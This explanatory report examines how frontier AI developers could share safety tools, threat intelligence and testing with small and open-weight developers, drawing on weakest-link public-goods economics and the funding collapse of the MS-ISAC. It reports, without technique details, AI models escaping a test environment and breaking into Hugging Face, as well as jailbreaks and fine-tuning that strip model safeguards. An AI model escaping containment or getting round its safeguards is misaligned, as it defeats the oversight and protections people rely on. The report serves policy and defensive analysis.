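# How frontier AI developers can share safety capacity with small developers and open-weight builders

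## Who lacks safety capacity, and what can be handed over

Safety capacity is the people, data, tools, knowledge and access that a developer needs to find and reduce the dangers of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A few large companies hold most of it. They employ specialists who attack their models before release, and they handle enough traffic to learn how people try to misuse those models. Many other developers release capable models with little of this capacity. Some of the large companies have begun to share some of theirs. Cybersecurity firms, online platforms and newsrooms faced much the same problem earlier and built institutions to deal with it.

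### The developers

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. A small developer is a company, university group or volunteer project that trains, adapts or serves models with few or no dedicated safety staff. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) opens with a likely example, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with too few speakers to attract commercial developers.

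Some small developers serve a model themselves, on machines they own or rent. They can see every request, so they could filter requests and ban abusive users, but someone has to build the filter and read the logs. Others build a product on a model that another company runs, such as a tutoring app that forwards pupils' questions to a frontier developer and displays the answers. The frontier developer's protections then cover the app too, but each company knows only part of what is happening, so neither can easily spot a customer who is misusing the app. The app's owner knows the customers, while the frontier developer may see only a single business account with a lot of traffic.

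Open-weight builders publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download, run and change the models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) separates this from open source in the strict sense, where the builder also releases the training data and code, as the research groups EleutherAI and Ai2 do. That is rare among well-known models. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full data recipe, so outsiders usually cannot look up what dangerous material such a model was trained on.

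Open-weight builders include large companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Amazon. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in signing an industry letter in favor of open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, while Anthropic did not. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla figures cited in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

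A popular developer can still be short of resources. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on July 17, 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve some of the demand.

Volunteer projects lack safety capacity because they cannot pay for it, so free tools and advice help them a good deal. Amazon or Alibaba could easily fund a large safety team, so if either releases a poorly protected model, it has chosen to spend its money elsewhere. Free tools and advice probably do much less for a company in that position.

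### How far open models trail in capability

Analysts usually measure the gap between open models and closed ones (those available only through the developer's own service) by how long ago the best closed model reached the level of today's best open model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this for general ability with the Progress Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, the Japanese version of its page comparing open-weight models, describes the index as an estimate from item response theory. This method from educational testing estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together, so that models that took different tests can be compared on one scale.

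On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points. Raschka found that the first publicly available closed model to reach that score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier, which gives the figure of about three months. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

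The size of the gap depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, and it grew to 93 over the next 29 days because no better open model came out. Raschka also compares only publicly available models, and frontier developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The published lag for open-weight models is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of the general index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on the cyber index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October 23). That puts it between two OpenAI models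 from six to seven months earlier, GPT-5.4, which scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5, which scored 162 in April. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

The evidence does not really support the conclusion that open models are twice as far behind in hacking as in everything else. Epoch took its measurement in October, after GLM-5.3's release in August and before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were out. If the gap is counted to the release date instead, the same scores put it at four or five months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the opposite pattern in an earlier Z.ai model, which lagged less in cyber ability than in general ability. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December in general ability and one from February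 in cyber ability.

How far open models appear to trail also depends on the test. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which may explain part of the difference. If so, a general index built largely on public tests would understate how far open models trail.

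The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap gives defenders who can use the best closed systems time to prepare before similar abilities are available without the same protections. AISI put the cyber gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The abilities that then become available are serious. In an Epoch experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

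### How far they trail in safety

A safeguard is any measure that stops people from using a model for harm, such as trained refusals, filters or account bans. The gap in safeguards looks larger, although nobody can express it in months.

SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. For GLM-5.2, Z.ai had published no safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. AISI found similar results with the open models it tested. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers simply asked again. CAISI was milder,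 calling GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

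*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's protections between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The paper was published for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so its findings call for some caution. But SaferAI and AISI, which sell no models, had found the same weakness in the previous version.

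Closed models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which each work for many different harmful requests. Google and xAI can at least patch their models once they learn of the problem.

### What one developer can give another

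Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking or misusing systems, how they do it, and what traces they leave. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models. Logs of a break-in like that can show which flaw the intruder used and what it touched afterwards, and another platform could search its own records for the same pattern. This information goes out of date quickly. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos says in The Next Web that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. In cybersecurity, organizations often share threat intelligence through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a member body that collects and distributes it for one sector.

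A classifier is a model that labels inputs or outputs, for example as harmful or harmless. The French developer Mistral has released a small one, Shieldstral, that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. A small developer can download it, write its own rules, and use it to screen what passes between its users and its model. Mistral says Shieldstral performs as well as models seven times its size, and a smaller model costs less to run for a developer that pays for its own computing.

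Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its flaws. FAR.AI's jailbreaks are a red-team finding. Another developer could try the same inputs on its own model and train against the ones that work. But anyone else who got a list of these inputs could use it to attack any model that hasn't been fixed. The list is therefore an information hazard, meaning true information that can cause harm if it spreads.

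An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In one of AISI's evaluations, "The Last Ones", a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and testers count how many of the attack's 32 steps it completes. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the full attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older. The recipient of an evaluation still has to pay to run it. A single full-length run cost about $85 with the Claude models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. The recipient also has to interpret the result, and AISI cannot tell from the step count alone whether a model that got stuck lacked the hacking skill or failed to keep track of a long plan.

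Lists of what to share tend to leave out skilled people. A test suite is of limited use to a team that has never run one. One remedy is to have outside specialists do the testing. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines, an American company that releases open-weight models, gave four outside organizations early access to its Inkling model. Each tested for a different kind of danger. Apollo Research, for instance, looked for scheming and sabotage.

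Access to strong models is the other item often left off the list. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Such programs, known as trusted access, give vetted users model abilities that the developer blocks for the public. The vetting leaves some people out. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies offer special access to researchers who study defense, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

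To share any of the six, the giver has to spend staff time or computing, or give up some secrecy. Recipients can benefit without ever contributing, which economists call free-riding, and the givers may stop if enough recipients do this. Companies also worry about lawsuits and regulators when they exchange information. The standard answer is a safe harbor, a legal rule that protects those who meet stated conditions from liability.

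### What changes when the weights are public

With a hosted model, every request passes through the developer's machines. A classifier can check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. The developer can also keep logs, notice that an account keeps asking about the same poison, and ban it. If someone finds a new jailbreak, the developer can adjust the filter for all users the next day or, in the worst case, switch the model off.

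The builder cannot enforce any of these safeguards on a downloaded copy. The user runs it on a private machine, where there is no account to ban and no log that the builder can read. A filter is a separate program, so the user can leave it out. The builder can publish a safer version, but the old files stay in circulation. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bases much of his case against powerful open weights on the point that nobody can revoke or update them after release.

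A model's refusals come from training, so they are included in the weights people download. They are easy to remove by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Thinking Machines fine-tuned its own models before release to produce versions that complied with harmful requests, and it does not count refusals as a lasting safeguard. The altered versions proved no more dangerous than open models already available. Researchers are trying to find protections that last after a model is downloaded, mainly by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

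Some services fall between hosting a model and releasing its weights. Thinking Machines' Tinker lets customers fine-tune a model while the weights stay on the company's machines, so the company can still monitor use and cut someone off. Any company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can do the same to those customers, but not to people who run the model on their own machines.

Evaluations, red-team findings and skilled testers are most valuable to an open-weight builder before release, while it can still change or withhold the model. Classifiers and information about abusive accounts are more useful to the companies that host the model afterwards. But no help given to builders or hosts can control what someone does with a private copy. Attackers can choose which model to use and have little reason to choose a well-guarded one. If they all chose the least guarded model, AI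 safety would be what economists call a weakest-link good, a shared benefit whose level depends on the member who contributes least.

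## Whether the least protected developer sets the risk for everyone

The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the idea of weakest-link goods in 1983 with the example of an imaginary low-lying island. Each resident builds the dyke along their own stretch of coast, and when the sea rises over the lowest stretch, it floods the whole island, including the land behind the higher dykes. If AI misuse works the same way, a frontier developer that wants to reduce it should pay to improve the least protected developer's safeguards instead of further improving its own.

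### Three ways protection can add up

A public good is something people benefit from whether or not they helped to pay for it. Economists used to assume that the amount available was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer added two other cases, in which the amount equals the smallest contribution (weakest-link) or the largest (best-shot). Finding a cure for a disease is a best-shot good, since only one laboratory needs to succeed.

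Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out who pays in each case, with computer security in mind. Member i puts in effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit, and gets a value of vᵢ if the system keeps working. The chance that it does is P(F), which rises with F but by less and less. Each member chooses the effort that maximizes

P(F(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢ · xᵢ

A member acting alone would add effort until the benefit of one more unit equaled its cost, so a member with a higher benefit-cost ratio vᵢ/cᵢ would add more.

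| Type of good | F | Who pays if nobody coordinates | Likely example in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | x₁ + x₂ | The member with the highest ratio pays for everything | Threat intelligence |
| Best-shot | max(x₁, x₂) | The member with the highest ratio pays for everything | A classifier that anyone can copy |
| Weakest-link | min(x₁, x₂) | Everyone matches the member with the lowest ratio | Safeguards, if attackers look for the weakest |

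With a summed good, the member that values the good most provides more than the others would have provided themselves, so they contribute nothing. With a weakest-link good, a member that cuts its effort also lowers its own protection, so it doesn't benefit from free-riding. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found, as predicted, that players free-rode least with weakest-link goods and most with best-shot goods.

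A single sharing program can involve all three types. If a frontier developer gives away a good classifier, it hardly matters that the recipients didn't build one. It matters more if companies read shared threat intelligence without contributing any, because each company sees different attacks. The classifier also protects nobody until even the least careful developer has installed it.

A weakest-link group can settle at any shared level of effort, from zero up to the most that its least interested member would choose, because nobody gains by changing effort alone. Varian found that the group reaches the top of this range if one member visibly moves first. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports an experiment that added uncertainty about how much protection the group needed. The uncertainty was especially harmful for a weakest-link good, where nobody can make up for one member's low contribution,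 but non-binding pledges helped. In Varian's model, a summed good becomes more reliable as the group grows, but a weakest-link good becomes less reliable because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds protection very expensive. This is discouraging for AI, which has many developers.

### An example with three developers

Protection is only half of what an attacker cares about. A model that never refuses is of little use if it knows nothing dangerous, so expected harm per attempt depends on two things:

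expected harm = (1 − share of attempts stopped) × help the model gives

In a hypothetical example, developer A stops 99% of harmful attempts, B stops 95% and C stops 40%. A successful attacker gets 1.0 unit of help from A's model, 0.8 from B's and 0.3 from C's. The attacker knows these numbers and picks the model with the highest expected harm.

| Change | A | B | C | Attacker picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
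| None | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 | C |
| A stops 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.18 | C |
| C stops 90% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | B |
| C stops 40%, but its model gives 0.05 units of help | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | B |

Improving A does not reduce the harm, because the attacker was never going to use A. Helping C cuts the harm by more than three quarters, from 0.18 to 0.04, but the gain ends once C stops about 87% of attempts, because the attacker then moves to B. Any further money should go to B, until B stops about 96% of attempts and the attacker switches back to C.

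In the last row, C is still the least protected developer but is no longer the weak link. The broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori may have no safety staff, but a hacker would get almost no help from its models. A donor that looks for the smallest safety team could easily pick the wrong developer.

The example also assumes that everyone knows where the weak link is. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, studied groups whose members know only their own costs. In their model, making protection cheaper for even one member benefits the whole group. This offers donors some reassurance, since probably none of them can measure (1 − share stopped) × help for every developer in the field.

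### When users can remove the safeguard

Now suppose that C publishes its weights. An attacker who strips out the safeguards faces no refusals, so the expected harm is 1 × 0.3 = 0.30, more than when C ran the model itself. If A donates better safeguards that raise the refusal rate of C's model for harmful requests from 40% to 90%, the expected harm from this attacker is still 0.30.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open weights, reports that AISI found a few dozen training examples were enough to remove a model's safeguards in minutes. It adds that closed models are also exposed if their developers sell fine-tuning, which researchers had used to remove the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. So B may be less safe than its 95% suggests if it lets customers fine-tune, though unlike C, it can still cut those customers off.

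C could still reduce the risk in two ways. It could make the underlying model less dangerous, for instance by keeping hazardous material out of the training data. If that lowered the model's help from 0.3 to 0.1 units, the expected harm would fall to 0.10 even if the model no longer refused any requests. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review for governments, cites evidence that such filtering prevents misuse more robustly than other methods, though it calls protections for open-weight models immature overall. Alternatively, C could keep the weights private and serve the model itself. With the donated safeguards in place, the expected harm would be 0.03.

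To choose between these, C has to know what its model can do without safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) presents free software for testing open-weight models as released and under attack. For C, the software would ideally show the difference between 0.18 and 0.30. This kind of help is still useful for open-weight models because C can use it before deciding whether to publish the weights.

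Suppose another builder has already released a model that gives 0.3 units of help and refuses nothing. Even if C filtered its data perfectly, or never released its model, the attacker would use the other one. This is close to the real situation, since anyone can keep a copy of GLM-5.2, which refused nothing in SaferAI's tests. Developers sometimes defend a release by arguing that it adds no risk beyond existing models, and under these assumptions the reasoning is sound. Helping open-weight builders therefore reduces the danger from determined attackers mainly when the next model would be more dangerous than anything people can already download. Such models tend to come from companies like Moonshot and Z.ai, so the most useful companies to help aren't small.

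### Attackers who don't shop around, and victims who protect themselves

Many attackers use whatever model is already on their phone instead of comparing models and picking the best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers.

This considerably changes the value of a donated safeguard. Suppose that C's weights are public and that 80% of attackers can't strip its safeguards. Those attackers get 0.18 from C before the donation, then move to B and get 0.04 after it. The skilled 20% get 0.30 both before and after. Average expected harm falls by more than half, from 0.204 to 0.092. But one skilled person can upload a stripped copy for everyone else. The 2025 update reports that people have already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to carry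 out harmful tasks or disable their safeguards. Once such a copy is easy to find, the unskilled attackers can get 0.30 as well.

Hirshleifer allowed for mixtures of this kind. In the correction that Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, published, the contributions stand in order from smallest to largest and each has a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_I x_I

This is an ordinary sum if every weight is 1, and a pure weakest-link good if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. AI misuse probably lies in between, with a heavy weight on the least protected developer and some weight on the others. Some attackers will try A first and give up when it refuses, so A's own safeguards still prevent some misuse.

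The three-developer example leaves out how the developers' protections affect one another. According to the 2026 report, attackers may be able to find flaws in closed models by studying a similar open-weight model, which avoids the monitoring that would make a direct search harder. If C's model is built much like A's, publishing it could lower A's 99%, which would give A a more direct reason to care about what C releases.

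Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, found a flaw in the island example. A nervous resident can build a dyke all the way around their own land, including the side that faces the neighbor. In Brooks's version, two people share a square island. The nervous one builds three sides' worth of dyke instead of two and stays dry whatever the neighbor does. This duplicates some work, because the two of them build five sides' worth in all, when four would have protected the whole island.

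Possible victims of AI misuse can also build their own defenses. Epoch's GLM-5.3 experiment on Firefox relied on security fixes that users had not yet received, so delivering fixes faster would have protected them from any developer's model. These defenses work less well against dangers such as biological weapons, which one organization can do little about alone. They are also expensive, because every hospital and bank needs its own, while C needs only one set of safeguards. But they still work against models whose safeguards have been removed.

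Open models can help build defenses. Thinking Machines cites the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, after fine-tuning a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The company also says that researchers had to study open weights directly to learn how shallow refusals are. It has a commercial interest in open models, but it accepts that their net effect on security is uncertain. The 0.30 for C's model includes the attacks it assists but not any it prevents, so a donor can't tell from that number alone whether the world would be better off if C kept the weights private.

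### Why one developer would pay for another, and in what form

C has less reason to protect its model than an islander has to build a dyke. A careless islander is flooded along with everyone else, but a developer whose model helps a fraudster rarely loses money to the fraud. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing developers that spend too little on safety because the hazard is shared, so each pays for all of its own caution and gets only part of the benefit. AI developers therefore have a stronger motive to free-ride than the pure weakest-link theory suggests.

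In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) analyzed a "weakest-target game", in which the attacker always breaks into the least protected computer and leaves the others alone. The owners nearly always spend more on protection than is best for the group, because each tries to stay just ahead of the weakest. Someone choosing an AI model to misuse behaves much like this attacker, but uses the weakest model to harm people other than its developer, so the developer has little of the incentive that made the computer owners overspend.

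Courts could create incentives for effort. Varian shows that a negligence rule can produce the best level of effort for a weakest-link good. The court sets a standard of care, and a member that falls short of it pays the others' losses if the system fails. Making members pay regardless of how careful they were does not, in general, produce that level of effort.

A has selfish reasons to help. More spending on its own safeguards achieves little, and if someone used C's model to cause a disaster, the resulting regulations would probably apply to A as well. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) quotes the economist Simon Vicary's observation that such gifts can "involve no altruism on the part of donors". *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) found that when members differ, agreements fail without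 payments between them. With well-designed payments, even an agreement that includes everyone can hold. But C can save money by falling behind if it expects A to step in each time.

A could give C money or safety tools. Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, compared the two in a game where a rich and a poor country first choose their gifts and then their own contributions. According to Lei and colleagues' summary, money may leave both countries better off than gifts in kind if the countries are equally efficient at producing the good. Caparrós and Finus add that the case for money is stronger if the recipient can produce the good more cheaply than the donor. In AI, the donor is usually the cheaper producer. A, for example, has already built its classifier and can copy it at almost no cost.

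Lei and colleagues wrote out a version of the game with formulas. The countries have a total wealth of w, of which the poor one owns a share b. Each gets satisfaction from its own consumption c and from the shared good G, according to

u = A · c^(1−a) · G^a

where A is a constant and a measures how much the countries care about the shared good. Without gifts, the poor country decides the outcome and G is a·b·w. The rich one gains by giving money only if b is below a/(1 + a). With a gift in kind, it adds h directly to the poor country's contribution, so that G = min(g_rich, g_poor + h). Caparrós and Finus point out that gifts in kind basically turn a weakest-link good into a summed one. Free-riding then becomes possible again, and if the gap in wealth is large enough, the rich country pays for everything.

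For the gaps that Lei and colleagues chose, the theory predicts that money and gifts in kind work equally well, with G at 3 either way. They tested this on 140 students in New Zealand, most of whom could give in only one of the two forms. Paired as rich and poor, the students played 30 rounds. Over the last 20, the average level of the shared good was:

| Endowments (rich, poor) | Gifts of money | Gifts in kind |
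|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2.42 | 2.20 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 2.46 | 2.77 |

Money worked better than gifts in kind when the gap was small, mainly because gifts in kind led to more mismatched contributions, which were wasted. When the gap was large, gifts in kind worked better, partly because poor players spent more of the money they received on themselves. Rich players who could choose preferred to give in kind, even when money would have worked better.

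The gap between a frontier developer and a volunteer project is far larger than the experiment's 8.25 to 1.75, so the experiment supports giving tools, testing time or staff. But the evidence is weak, because students dividing tokens are very different from companies with products to sell.

### Help that speeds up a rival or encourages risks

A developer that receives help may use it to build more capable models. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled this for subsidized computing power, which developers split between performance (p) and safety (s):

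p = B · X_p^β and s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing used for performance and safety, and α and β describe how quickly each improves as its computing increases. A and B are constants. The important term is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance, and a disaster harms everyone.

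With identical developers, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, because performance then increases faster than safety. Subsidizing one developer can also lower overall safety if the subsidy is small. A large enough subsidy leaves rivals unable to compete, so the recipient can be more careful. The most important result for sharing is that helping a lagging developer catch up leads the competitors to cut corners on safety when safety and performance conflict strongly. Jensen and colleagues think such a strong conflict is the likelier case. Even subsidizing a developer that is somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often does harm.

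*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some reason to think the opposite. Its players' unsafe choices followed their position in the race more closely than the level of risk or their personal attitude to it. If developers take risks because they are losing, helping them catch up might make them take fewer. Neither work examined gifts of safety tools, which are harder than computing power to turn into performance, but a free classifier still saves its recipient money to spend on anything. Attaching conditions is one way around the problem. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Stafford and Trager which found that a leader with a clear enough advantage has an incentive to share some technology with a laggard that agrees to leave the race.

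Safety help can also lead a developer to take more risks. Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, and a developer with better safeguards may release a model it would otherwise have held back. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer systems. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough, and that people also need to think about how developers will use it.

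This objection is much more serious if C publishes its weights. If C runs the model itself and the donated safeguards stop 90% of attempts, its next model would have to give 1.8 units of help, six times as much as the current one, before expected harm returned to the original 0.18. C would have to become very reckless to release such a model. If the weights are public, a determined attacker removes the safeguards, so any extra capability that C felt safe enough to release adds to the harm. If the donation persuaded C to publish a model with 0.6 units of help instead of 0.3, it would double the harm this attacker could do. A donor should therefore ask an open-weight builder to test each new model with its safeguards removed, and to base the release decision on that result.

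## Cybersecurity information sharing centers

Banks, hospitals and water utilities have long used information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) to warn one another about attacks. According to Health-ISAC's *ISAC chief on CISA security rollbacks*, the financial sector's center started in 1999 and a National Council of ISACs followed in 2003. The members of a center are often competitors, and many are too small to study attackers themselves. They mainly share threat intelligence, which is a summed good in Varian's terms, so in theory a few members will supply most of it while the rest free-ride.

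### How a warning reaches the members

Suppose ransomware locks the computers in a small county's tax office. An IT worker there calls the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves American state and local governments and has analysts on duty around the clock. The worker sends the analysts the email that carried the malware and the address of the server the malware contacted.

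The analysts remove the county's name and any taxpayers' details, because other counties don't need them and victims would report less if their names got out. The analysts then check that the server really belongs to the attacker, since malware also contacts ordinary services, and blocking one of those could cut members off from a site they need. They also look for the server's address in other members' data, where a match would suggest a campaign against many governments.

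The warning then gets a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of rules on how widely a recipient may share information. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the protocol. The current version has four colors, one of which has a stricter variant.

| Label | Who may see the information | What might carry it in the county's case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people who receive it directly | The county's name and its talks with the attacker |
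| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it | A flaw in the tax software that its maker hasn't fixed |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organization who need it | The server's address, while police are watching the server |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A description of how the attackers work |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to install an update |

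Whoever supplies the information chooses its label, and recipients need the supplier's permission to share it more widely. The system depends on trust, so a member that ignores the labels can expect to receive less information in future.

Members receive the warning as text for their staff and as indicators for their machines, such as server addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. A firewall can load the indicators automatically if they come in a standard format such as STIX. The MS-ISAC also runs a filter that stops members' computers from looking up the addresses of malicious websites. Once analysts add the attacker's server to the filter, it protects every member that uses it, even if nobody there reads the alert.

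Notices from these centers can be modest. On July 16, 2026, the water sector's center, WaterISAC, sent out *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), labeled TLP:CLEAR. Most of it summarized a public announcement about a new federal program. An analyst's note made it relevant to water utilities by adding that WaterISAC was taking part in the program and that its members could apply to join.

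An AI developer could report a jailbreak in much the same way, using TLP:AMBER+STRICT to restrict the report to the companies that need to fix their models. The labels work less well for volunteer projects because they are designed for organizations that can separate staff from the public. Many open-weight projects discuss their work in public channels with contributors who have never met. Such a project would probably have to name one or two people to receive restricted warnings.

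### What the Multi-State ISAC charges

The MS-ISAC is a division of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, and its membership was free until 2025. The center's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services* lists the new fees, which depend on an organization's budget or a state's population.

| Member | Annual fee |
|---|---|
| Organization with a budget under $25 million | $1,495 |
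| Organization with a budget over $1 billion | $29,995 |
| State or territory with under 1 million people, including its local bodies | $175,000 |
| State with 15 to 25 million people, including its local bodies | $850,000 |

The fee covers threat intelligence, monitoring by the analysts and help after an attack. An organization with a budget under $25 million that cannot afford it can ask for a free first year. Some of the most useful protection costs extra, such as a managed sensor that watches a network for intruders. The sensor starts at $930 a month without hardware, so a small town that bought one would pay at least $12,655 a year, including the fee.

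Membership may still be a bargain. *Advancing Collective Cyber Defense Across the SLTT Community*, from the Center for Internet Security, cites a 2025 study which found that the market value of the services could reach or exceed $200,000 for a single organization. But that figure comes from the seller, and joining doesn't save a town $200,000 if it could never have spent that much on security.

### What happened when the federal money stopped

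For about two decades, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) paid for most of this under a cooperative agreement, which the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive valued at $48.5 million a year. In February 2025 the Trump administration withdrew about $1 million, which effectively closed a group for election security. It withdrew another $10 million in March. In August it barred local governments from using federal cybersecurity grants to pay the new fees, and on September 30 it let the agreement expire.

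The administration called the services redundant. Robert Beach, a member of the MS-ISAC's executive committee, countered that the center supplied more than 90% of the state and local threat intelligence that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) distributed. If Beach is right, the funding helped the federal government as well as small towns, because the government learned about attacks it would otherwise have missed.

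On the day the funding ended, the MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories. By June 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, it had 5,618, about 70% fewer. The remaining members were 21 states, two territories, roughly 2,700 local bodies that had joined on their own, and 2,895 organizations that belonged through a statewide membership.

Most of the members that left seem to have done so for lack of money. Washington State dropped out because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost shared information about current threats. Kentucky left after reviewing its own security programs and deciding that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment", which is more worrying for supporters of ISACs than a lack of money. Connecticut found the money to stay but wasn't sure it could do so again.

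The center's own account is more positive. *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (Kizzee, 2026) reports that it has passed 5,000 members under the new model. The center also claims that statewide memberships cover close to 28,000 organizations, well above its old peak of about 19,000, but the 28,000 figure counts every organization entitled to join. Only about a tenth as many had enrolled through their states in June, although the two counts may come from different months. GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model* reports that Texas alone bought coverage for more than 6,000 organizations.

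Removing the fee isn't enough to get small organizations to take part, because someone still has to tell them about the offer and help them set up the tools. The MS-ISAC has cut staff and now has fewer people to do this. An employee used to welcome new members, who now get a self-guided tour of a website.

Small members could not have replaced the federal money. In June the center had 1,592 members in its lowest price tier, 254 of which received free or discounted membership. If the other 1,338 each paid the full $1,495, their fees would total about $2 million a year, or 4% of the old agreement. The Center for Internet Security had been adding about $1 million a month from its own funds in 2025, and its president, John Gilligan, would not say how long subsidies would continue.

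A center for sharing AI safety capacity would have similar finances. A frontier developer could cover a $1,495 annual fee for each of a thousand small developers for about $1.5 million a year, a small expense for a company of that size. Analysts would cost more, and the center would struggle if its main sponsor stopped funding it.

### Who contributes

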